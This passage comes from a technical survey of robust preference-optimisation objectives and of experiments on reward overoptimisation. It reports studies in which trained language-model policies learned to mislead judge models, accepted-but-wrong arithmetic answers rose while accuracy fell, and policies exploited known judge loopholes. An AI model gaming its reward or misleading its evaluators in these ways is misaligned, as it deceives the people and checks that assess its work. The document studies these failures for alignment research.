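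Xu and colleagues' other method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples must be moved to turn one dataset into another. The set can therefore include comparisons that nobody made. Solving this version exactly is impractical for a language model, so WDPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when an example changes slightly. The theorem behind this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This suits sampling error, which shrinks at the same rate, but not a difference between two populations.

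Xu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the robust solution for log-linear policies, provided the comparisons remain informative under every distribution in the set. With n comparisons, the error in the policy's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), against n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons rather than four times as many. A better proof might close this gap. These rates describe how fast training finds the robust solution for a chosen set, whether or not that set includes the evaluation judge.

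### Uncertain prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies the same idea to each stage of reward-based training, and to DPO. It mainly uses total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. In a batch of ten equally weighted prompts with ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves all the weight from the two prompts on which the policy does best to the one on which it does worst, whose weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

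Their method reweights whole comparisons while fitting the reward model, much as KLDPO does. While training the policy, it reweights only the prompts and treats the fitted reward as correct. This second step protects against users who ask different questions, but not against a judge who scores the same answers differently.

Even the protection against new prompts depends on the policy being unable to choose its responses to each prompt independently. If it could, the ordinary KL-regularised optimum would already be best for every prompt, and so for every mixture of prompts, and reweighting would change nothing. Reweighting matters for real models because they use the same parameters for every prompt, so doing better on one can mean doing worse on another.

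The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this approach with robust control, in which engineers guard against errors in their model of how a machine will respond. Researchers have also applied the approach to several other parts of training. For example, *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) places the uncertainty on spans of tokens within responses, but reports that its method lacks formal guarantees against worst-case safety failures.

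### Uncertain labels

An adversary that can reweight prompts and responses as well as preferences may concentrate on prompts and responses that rarely occur. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes training too cautious. In their view, developers control how they collect prompts and responses and can reduce uncertainty about both by collecting more data, whereas uncertainty about preferences persists. This argument is reasonable for training data but less convincing for deployment, where users choose the prompts.

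DPO-PRO keeps the prompts and responses fixed and treats only the label as uncertain. It needs a soft label q, the estimated probability that one response beats the other, and considers every probability p with (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ. If the policy favours the response whose estimated probability of winning is q, the worst-case p is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative. Because this formula gives the worst case directly, the method needs no inner optimisation and adds almost no computation.

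With ρ = 0.05, a label of 60% falls to 49%, so the best fit is an even split, while a label of 95% falls only to 90%. Kim and colleagues show that the method amounts to penalising confident predictions where the label is uncertain. This is sensible when the labels' uncertainty is accurate, but the method corrects a judge's confident errors the least.

Yes-or-no labels get no correction, because q(1 − q) is zero when q is 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing these labels with values slightly above 0 or below 1, or averaging votes from several annotators or from repeated queries to a language model. Repeated queries to one model measure its consistency, so a consistent bias produces a confident label.

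The earlier method Dr. DPO also targets noise in the comparisons. Another approach assumes that a known fraction of labels are wrong and corrects for that fraction. Kim and colleagues consider such assumptions about noise too strong in practice.

### Uncertain groups

If the developer knows who supplied each comparison, the ambiguity set can consist of mixtures of annotator groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization computes a DPO loss for each group and trains against the worst weighting of those losses. MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from the data, fits a reward model to each, and maximises the lowest reward among the groups.

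Suppose 60% of users value a short answer at 1 and a long one at 0, the other 40% have the opposite values, and everyone values a medium-length answer at 0.55. Maximising average utility selects the short answer, which averages 0.6 but is worth 0 to the minority. Maximising the worse-off group's utility selects the medium answer, which a judge from either group would value at 0.55.

That second calculation does not depend on group sizes. If the minority were 1% of users, the max–min policy would still give the medium answer, and average utility would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. When each user's group is known, the group-specific policies of Brodkey and colleagues avoid this compromise.

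*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) limits how far the group shares can move and combines this with uncertainty about prompts and labels, using a separate radius for each of the three. The group radius is the total share that can shift between groups. For prompts, the adversary makes small changes to each prompt's numerical representation without changing the responses. For labels, the adversary may reverse a fraction ρ of the verdict on each comparison.

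The label part adds ρ · max(m, 0) to DPO's loss, where m = β log z_w − β log z_l. This removes the infinite target for m that Fisch and colleagues identified in DPO. The loss is now lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 at ρ = 0.05 and corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%. This target restricts the policy very little, because at β = 0.1 the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one can still rise by a factor of about six trillion.

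Separate radii let a developer guard strongly against new groups, for example, without discounting every label, but they add settings to choose. In Jian and Yang's convergence theorem, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons in the smallest group, so the guarantee depends on how much data that group has.

In practice, none of these methods adds responses that labellers never compared, so a policy can still move towards a rare response with an inflated reward. The χ² penalty addresses this coverage problem.

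### Robust Nash Alignment

Most of these methods also assume Bradley–Terry preferences. Ahmed and colleagues drop that assumption and make the preference model itself uncertain, inside the KL-regularised game that defines a Nash policy. For each prompt, their method looks for

max_π min_ν min_p { P_p(π ≻ ν) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · KL(ν‖π_ref) }.

The developer chooses the policy π, and the adversary chooses both a rival policy ν and a preference model p from the ambiguity set. The model p consists of the probability, for each pair of responses, that one beats the other, and these preferences may be cyclic.

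To measure the distance from the estimated model p*, the method adds up a divergence over all the pairs:

Σ [p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*))] ≤ ρ.

Each term is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, and ρ limits the divergence across all the pairs together. Moving a preference from p* to an even split produces a divergence of −½ log(4p*(1 − p*)) nats.

| Estimated preference | Cost of levelling it (nats) | Such pairs that a budget of 0.2 can level |
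|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.0018 | 110 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.223 | none |
| 95% | 0.830 | none |

The adversary can therefore overturn many narrow majorities with the same amount of change it would need to overturn one clear majority. This suits the problem of fragile consensus, which Ahmed and colleagues set out to address.

Suppose the preference model again estimates that the short answer beats the long one 60% of the time, and that there is no KL penalty. With a budget of 0.01, the adversary can lower the 60% only to 53%. The short answer still wins under every judge in the set, so the robust policy always gives it, as the ordinary Nash policy does.

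With a budget of 0.05, the set contains judges that prefer the short answer to the long one between 44% and 75% of the time. In the worst case, a policy that always gives the short answer wins only 44.3% of comparisons against the long answer. The robust policy gives the short answer 81% of the time and the long one 19%, and it wins at least 45.4% of comparisons against any rival under any judge in the set. In this example, mixing the two answers raises the worst-case win rate by about one percentage point.

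That guarantee is below 0.5, as the method's guarantees usually are. A rival policy can always copy the robust policy and win half the time, so the optimal value, V(ρ), is never above 0.5. The robust policy's win rate against the reference policy is at least V(ρ) + β · KL(π‖π_ref). This bound guarantees an improvement only if β · KL(π‖π_ref) is greater than 0.5 − V(ρ). Otherwise it only limits how much worse than the reference policy the robust policy can be, and keeping the reference policy would avoid that risk.

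### A game with four players

Standard algorithms can handle the structure of the ordinary two-player Nash game, but adding a choice of preference model breaks that structure. Suppose the adversary can choose between two rivals. It could pick either one and use its whole budget to make judges favour that rival. Each of these two plans may be better than any similar plan, so a method that improves a plan in small steps can get stuck on the worse one.

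Once the rival plays its best reply, the payoff is a concave function of the preference model. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The shared budget also makes the problem harder, because the adversary can't treat each pair of responses separately.

Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier problem, the proxy game. They replace the fixed budget with a price γ, called a multiplier, and add

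γ · (divergence of p from p* − ρ)

to the payoff. The game then has four players. The policy and the multiplier try to raise the payoff, while the rival and the adversarial preference model try to lower it. If the adversary exceeds its budget, the multiplier rises and makes further changes more expensive.

Changing the rival and the preference model at the same time can lower the payoff by more than the two separate changes combined. The proof needs the KL penalty on the rival and the penalty γ on the preference model to outweigh this interaction, which they do whenever β · γ ≥ 1/4. The minimum penalty, γ_min, must therefore be at least 1/(4β).

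All four players update at once. Each uses twice its current gradient minus the previous one, a correction that steadies updates which could otherwise become unstable. The result is the average of the policies over T steps. Ahmed and colleagues prove that its worst-case value falls short of the optimum by at most

C/T + δ + ρ · γ_min.

C is a constant that depends on the settings, and δ is how far the algorithm keeps every preference probability from 0 and 1. Since C grows as δ shrinks, the best choice of δ makes the sum of these two terms fall as 1/√T. The last term doesn't depend on T. It arises because the adversary incurs at least the minimum penalty for every change, even where the exact problem would call for a lower one.

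The constant C can be huge. With three equally likely responses and β = 0.05, C/T falls to 0.01 only after more than 100 billion steps. The algorithm may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

For language models, Ahmed and colleagues train a sampled version that compares one pair of responses at a time. The rival is a second copy of the model with its own small set of trainable weights. The adversary is a small network that adjusts the preference between two responses using seven numbers about them, so its adjustments can reflect only what those numbers capture. In this version, the budget ρ limits the average change per sampled comparison instead of the total over all pairs.

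### What the theorem certifies

Because γ_min must be at least 1/(4β), the term ρ · γ_min is at least ρ/(4β). In their games with three responses, Ahmed and colleagues set β to 0.05 and included a radius of ρ = 0.2. The term is then at least 1.0, the whole range of a win probability, so even a policy that lost every comparison would satisfy the theorem. At ρ = 0.01 the term can be as low as 0.05, which is small enough for the theorem to give a useful limit.

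The ordinary Nash policy, which needs no robust training, provides a benchmark. By Pinsker's inequality, a judge within ρ of the estimated model differs from it by at most √(ρ/2) on any pair, so the judge can lower any policy's win rate by at most the same amount. Since no rival beats the Nash policy under the estimated model, the Nash policy's worst-case value is within √(ρ/2) of the robust optimum.

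| β | ρ | Least possible loss term in the theorem | Largest possible shortfall of the ordinary Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The theorem can give a better guarantee than this benchmark only if ρ is below 8β², which is 0.02 at β = 0.05. The last two rows use the settings of the language-model runs, where the threshold is 0.0002. A larger β would help, but at ρ = 0.2, β would have to be 1 to bring the loss term down to 0.05. With β = 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7.

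Ahmed and colleagues have a stronger version of the theorem without this loss term. It assumes that the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the adversary's budget is at least a positive constant γ_min for every policy and every rival. This can't be true as stated, because when the rival copies the policy, the result is a draw under every judge. The adversary then gains nothing from its budget, so the optimal multiplier is zero.

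The proof would still work if the assumption held only for the most damaging rival to each policy, but even this weaker assumption fails at the larger radii. The optimal multiplier is never above 1/√(8ρ), so it can reach the required minimum of 1/(4β) only if ρ is at most 2β². At β = 0.05, that means a radius of at most 0.005. With ρ = 0.2 and the same β, the optimal multiplier is at most 0.8, but the minimum is 5.

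These calculations concern the proof, and a trained policy may be much more robust than the theorem can show. When there are only a handful of responses, a developer can compute the policy's worst case directly. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee. The experiments also don't run the exact algorithm that the theorem covers.

### Choosing the radius

Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of the radius ρ to domain experts or users, and suggest using statistical bounds when the concern is limited data. For one pair of responses with 100 labels, a standard approximation gives a radius of 0.019 for 95% confidence. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and with 100 labels on each pair the radius is about 0.21. Few developers have 2,800 labels for one prompt, so most rely on a preference model that generalises from other prompts. A formula based on label counts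 doesn't account for that model's errors.

A radius chosen this way shrinks as labels accumulate, until the set contains little besides the labellers' own preferences. Suppose the labellers prefer the short answer 60% of the time and the evaluation judge prefers it only 30% of the time. The judge is then 0.184 nats from the estimate, but with 1,600 labels the statistical radius is 0.0012, so the set excludes the judge that will score the policy.

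Widening the set to include a known kind of disagreement can also let in unrelated ones. For the flattering answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, moving the preference on a single pair from the language-model judges' roughly 80% to the human 50% takes a radius of about 0.223. That radius would also let the adversary move ten 60% preferences unrelated to flattery to 50%. A developer who suspects flattery in particular would do better with a short list of specific alternatives, like the family of reward models that Fisch and colleagues use.

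Because the budget limits the total distance over all pairs, small disagreements on many pairs can use more of it than a sharp disagreement on one. If the estimate is 60% on all 28 pairs, a judge who is indifferent on every pair is at a distance of 0.57. A judge who departs sharply from the estimate on only one pair can be closer. With more responses there are more pairs, so the same ρ allows less disagreement per pair on average.

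If the evaluation judge is outside the set, the guarantee weakens by at most the judge's largest difference from the closest preference model in the set. An ordinary Nash policy's guarantee weakens in the same way. If the difference is 40 percentage points, the guarantee may be worthless.

Making the set large enough to cover every possible judge also has a drawback, because the labellers' preferences no longer influence the policy. In the example with two answers, a radius of 0.92 is large enough to include both a judge who always prefers the long answer and one who always prefers the short answer. The robust policy then gives each answer half the time, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%, even though 60% of labellers preferred the short answer.

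Part of this caution comes from measuring the worst result in absolute terms. Suppose a generous judge scores response A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, while a harsh judge scores them at 0.05 and 0.10. Maximising the worst score means always giving B, which scores 0.05 more than A with the harsh judge but 0.8 less with the generous one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead minimises the worst regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best policy's score under the same judge. In this example, the policy with the smallest worst regret gives A 94% of the time, and its average score is within 0.05 of the best under either judge.

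KLDPO has a similar weakness. If people split evenly on a pair, no policy can bring its average loss below 0.69, so KLDPO gives it more weight and gives less to pairs where training could still reduce the loss. Minimising worst-case regret instead would exclude the part of the loss that no policy can avoid, but the worst case would still be taken over the same ambiguity set, so the developer would still have to decide which judges to include.

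## Experiments: policies trained on one judge and scored by another

The theoretical guarantees depend on how much the two judges differ, which a developer rarely knows in advance. Researchers can measure the effect of this difference directly by training a policy on one judge, scoring it with another at regular intervals, and checking whether the two scores rise together.

### A model in place of people

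Paying people to score a policy dozens of times during training is expensive, so most experiments use a large model as the gold-standard judge instead. Researchers have it label a set of responses and fit a smaller model, the training judge, to those labels. They then train a policy against the training judge and score the results with both judges. If the scores diverge, the training judge has failed to reproduce the gold-standard judge's verdicts, which the researchers treat as the truth.

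Scoring policies with a gold-standard model makes the measurement clean, but it leaves out much of what separates real judges. The model has one set of preferences, whereas users disagree with one another and change their minds. It also supplies the training labels, so the training judge learns from the same preferences that are later used for scoring. If training fails under these conditions, there is little reason to expect better results with people whose preferences the developer never collected. Success would be much weaker evidence, because people may reject responses that the gold-standard model scores highly.

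### Gold-standard scores against KL distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised policies against those judges by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling. As optimisation continued, the training judge's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell.

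Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold-standard score to zero. Two formulas fitted the later scores well:

- *Best-of-N*: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
- *Reinforcement learning*: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the training judge. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. A policy that goes well past the peak can therefore lose everything it gained, even though its training reward is at its highest.

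Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N to reach the same point on its curve, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too loose or too tight for the other.

Larger training judges raised the peak gold-standard score, and so did fitting them to more comparisons, although judges fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

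Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold-standard score at any given distance was the same as without a penalty. The effect was like early stopping, or ending training before the score starts to fall.

Early stopping can limit harm, and a penalty of the right strength could hold a policy near its peak gold-standard score. But that peak is no higher than the one an unpenalised run passes through, and the developer needs gold-standard scores to find it. The penalty raised the training reward at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between the two judges' scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

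### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it shows a similar rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use other loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As smaller values of β let the policies move further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell.

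The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when the win rate replaced the gold-standard score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore suggest that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. A developer who tested only the final policy could easily blame the value of β when the run had gone on too long.

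This is a looser test than the one with a gold-standard reward model. People supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 did the scoring, so part of the decline may reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgements. Rafailov and colleagues also measured how accurately each policy's implied reward predicted which summary people had chosen. For DPO and SLiC, that accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate.

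### Training judges that reason

The reasoning-judge study by Liu and colleagues uses the same design with newer models. Its gold-standard judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The team had it score responses from 0 to 9, and used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly, while the reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first.

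The team trained three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges. It used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about five days. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies on 1,000 prompts that were not used in training.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. By the end of training, all the policies trained with these judges showed severe overoptimisation under the gold-standard judge. As in the 2022 experiments, larger training judges delayed the decline in the gold-standard score and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline.

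### A sweep of KL penalties

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty with the largest non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy. They set β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and overoptimisation appeared at every value.

It is less clear how far the training reward rose under the stronger penalties. The paper associates high training rewards with weights "larger than 0.01", but a stronger penalty should make a high reward harder to reach, so "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". If so, the stronger penalties limited the training reward without protecting the gold-standard score.

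Even β = 0.1 is a weak penalty here, because GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation within each group of responses. If we treat that standard deviation as fixed, β = 0.1 allows the odds of one response over another to increase 22,000-fold, as in the earlier examples, for each standard deviation by which its reward is higher. The penalty also weakens during training. As the responses become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, so the same difference in reward counts for more.

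The sweep is therefore good evidence, for one judge and one policy, against relying on penalties up to β = 0.1. It doesn't test the strong penalties at which the theoretical floor becomes useful. A penalty of β = 1 would limit the harm far more, but leave the policy much less room to improve.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

Developers usually choose a training judge by checking its verdicts on a fixed set of responses. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 such examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then compared these scores with the results of training.

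| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning trained on scores alone | 85.1 | Fell |

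The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation, while a much smaller one with lower agreement produced policies that scored well. The outcomes differed according to whether the training judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason from the scores alone did no better in training than the non-reasoning judges.

The length of the reasoning traces also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on traces averaging 43 tokens led to more severe overoptimisation than one trained on traces of about 200 tokens, and traces averaging nearly 1,000 tokens gave the best results. A developer who wants to satisfy human users has no comparable record of those users' reasoning to learn from.

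### High scores from misled judges

The table shows high final gold-standard scores for policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, but not for those trained on non-reasoning judges. The high scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the judge instead of answering better. All 100 examples they examined from one Llama policy used the same strategy.

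The judge's instructions already required very low marks for responses written to obtain a high score. The team revised the instructions several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on another judge. For the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, the study used GPT-4.1 to compare each response with one from a baseline model. The judge, prompts and scoring method all differed from those used in training. The Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge still scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on a separate set of hard prompts.

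A second Llama policy, trained on an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It too had learned to mislead the judge. The Qwen-based policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the strategy doesn't transfer equally well from every starting model.

The Llama policies improved under the gold-standard judge and scored highly with GPT-4.1, but their responses were poor. If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they could have reported these runs as successful tests of robustness to a different judge. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the weakness that the policy has learned to exploit.

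### Reasoning judges in a second study

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached a different result on reasoning judges. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. The training judges were smaller Qwen3 models, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. The policies learned to write stories through online DPO, in which the training judge repeatedly compares new pairs of responses from the current policy.

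At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained on the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-standard rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

One experiment compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at several points in its training. A version that agreed with the gold standard on 79.2% of a fixed test set produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Test-set ranking was again a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy.

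The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Raychev and colleagues' set-up, the gold-standard judge gave only verdicts, so the reasoning judges could not learn from its reasoning. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when they learned from scores alone. Raychev and colleagues' main results for the story-writing policies cover only about 460 steps, whereas the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' runs began after step 700.

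Raychev and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002 and found that the weakest penalty gave the highest gold-standard rating. Among the checkpoints with a recorded KL divergence, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as β fell. The recorded divergence, which was smoothed, was about 15 times larger at the smallest β. This fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where a strong penalty stops a policy before it has made most of its gains. The experiment doesn't show that the weakest penalty would still be best in a longer run.

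Again, a high gold-standard rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. When a different Qwen3 judge compared policies trained with the two kinds of judge, those trained with the verdict-only judge won about half of the comparisons (42 of 80). No people rated the stories. The gold standard agreed with Reddit votes 79% of the time, but those votes were on stories by human writers, which may be very different from what an optimised policy produces.

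### Accurate judges and useful rewards

A less accurate training judge can be more useful, because a policy learns only from differences between scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 3 billion or 20 billion parameters to train policies to answer medical and scientific questions, then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results. The training judges assessed answers against a list of criteria for each question, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10.

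With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate in all four settings tested. Ratings also produced fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response has the same score. For one policy, the average score on scientific questions rose from 0.383 to 0.402. Most of the differences were this small, and across both judges ratings produced the better policy in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

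Using a detailed list of criteria as the reward doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that used such a list, the gold-standard score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240.

### Judges of arithmetic

For some tasks, a program can replace the gold-standard model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies on school arithmetic problems with known answers, without a KL penalty. The training judges saw each problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps.

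| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The judges accepted more answers in every case, but the policy solved no more problems. Weak judges did the most damage. Within each model family the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were not equally easy to fool.

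To check whether the judges caused these results, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy then improved by about five percentage points, which it had not done with any of the judges. The smaller policy showed no detectable improvement even with correct answers, so its failure to improve was not specific to the judges. However, the falls to 9% and 2% were specific to the judges, because the smaller policy's accuracy was 32% after training with the correct answers.

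Checking a judge beforehand was somewhat useful in this test, unlike in those by Liu and colleagues. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers later. The correlation was −0.69 over 12 pairings of policy and judge, with a wide margin of error (−0.94 to −0.14). Wang also picked a more elaborate predictor using the first eight pairings. It did no better than this simple measure on three new judges, though three are too few for a firm conclusion.

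### Predicting which errors training will find

A judge's accuracy reflects all its errors, but a policy can learn to exploit only the errors it comes across. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a measure they call exposure. For each type of empty answer that a judge might wrongly accept, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

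Their training used 256 responses per step. Suppose the policy produces one type of empty answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Then about 6.1 of these answers are rewarded per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.6). If the policy produces another type 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, only about 2.3 are rewarded. The policy should exploit the 4% type first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the 1% type.

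Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 known types of empty answer. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first type to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that type in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's initial behaviour alone identified it in 2. In six further runs, they planted only two types, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure gave the correct prediction in all six.

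The success depends partly on how they prepared the policies. They first trained the policies to give these answers occasionally, because the original 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Without that preparation, the model exploited none of them in 300 steps. The runs also had no KL penalty.

Exposure predicts which error a policy exploits first, but the policy may end up with a different one. In several runs, a type of answer that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first. This may be because the KL-regularised optimum gives the reward more weight as β gets smaller. If the reward equals the acceptance rate in the example, the 4% type is more common at the optimum when β is above about 0.22, but at β = 0.1 the 1% type is about five times as common as the 4% type.

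*CriticHack* (2026) uses the same formula to predict which failures training will amplify in robot policies. It finds that a particular failure can become more common even as the overall success rate rises, so a second judge that reports only an average could miss it.

Fixing a judge's most easily exploited error may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the type of answer that the policy had previously exploited first. The policy switched to exploiting another type, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

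Checking for exposure also requires a list of errors to look for. All 14 error types came from earlier research, and the check measures how often a policy produces them before training. Such a list could easily miss a strategy that develops during training, like the one Liu and colleagues' policies used to mislead gpt-oss-120b.

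## Experiments: tests of the proposed objectives

Experimenters usually test a new objective by training two policies on the same comparisons, one with the new objective and one with DPO or another KL-regularised method, and having a judge score both. This tests robustness only to the extent that the judge disagrees with the comparisons. In some trials the experimenters created the disagreement and knew exactly what it was. In others they used a different language model as the judge and did not control how its preferences differed from those in the comparisons.

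### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data, which contains preference comparisons made by people. The reference policy was a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the trained policies' summaries against a baseline, and each result is an average over three training runs.

With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a standard setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. After two passes, χPO won 56.1% and DPO 50.3%, and after four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%.

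These figures exaggerate χPO's advantage, because its penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β. χPO's policies stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. DPO with a larger β might have held up better, but the trial included no β above 0.05. DPO also peaked after about half a pass, so stopping early would have avoided some of its losses.

The trial is better evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings. After one pass, a tenfold cut in β lowered χPO's score by about six points and DPO's by about 41. That tolerance matters to a developer who can't consult the second judge during training and so doesn't know which β to use or when to stop. However, χPO's eight-point drop between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05 suggests that it can still overoptimise.

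GPT-4o is a different judge from the labellers, but it was not chosen for how its judgements differ from theirs. The trial mainly tests what happens when a policy overfits a limited set of comparisons, which is also the problem χPO's theorem addresses.

### Trials of correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues studied cases where the training reward differs from the true reward. They report that a χ² penalty on occupancy measures prevented reward hacking more effectively than existing approaches, and they recommend replacing the KL penalty in preference training with it.

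Part of that success may come from comparing occupancy measures instead of individual actions. This makes no difference for a model that writes a single response, so success with multi-step agents may overstate the benefit for an ordinary chat model. An experimenter who has both rewards can also calculate the correlation that sets the penalty's strength, which a developer could only estimate.

### Distillation on data with a length bias

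Fisch and colleagues introduced a known length bias into their training data. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used this "oracle" to relabel every pair and to score the trained policies. After relabelling, the longer summary won 61% of the time. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Every label therefore agreed with the evaluation judge, and the bias came entirely from which pairs they kept.

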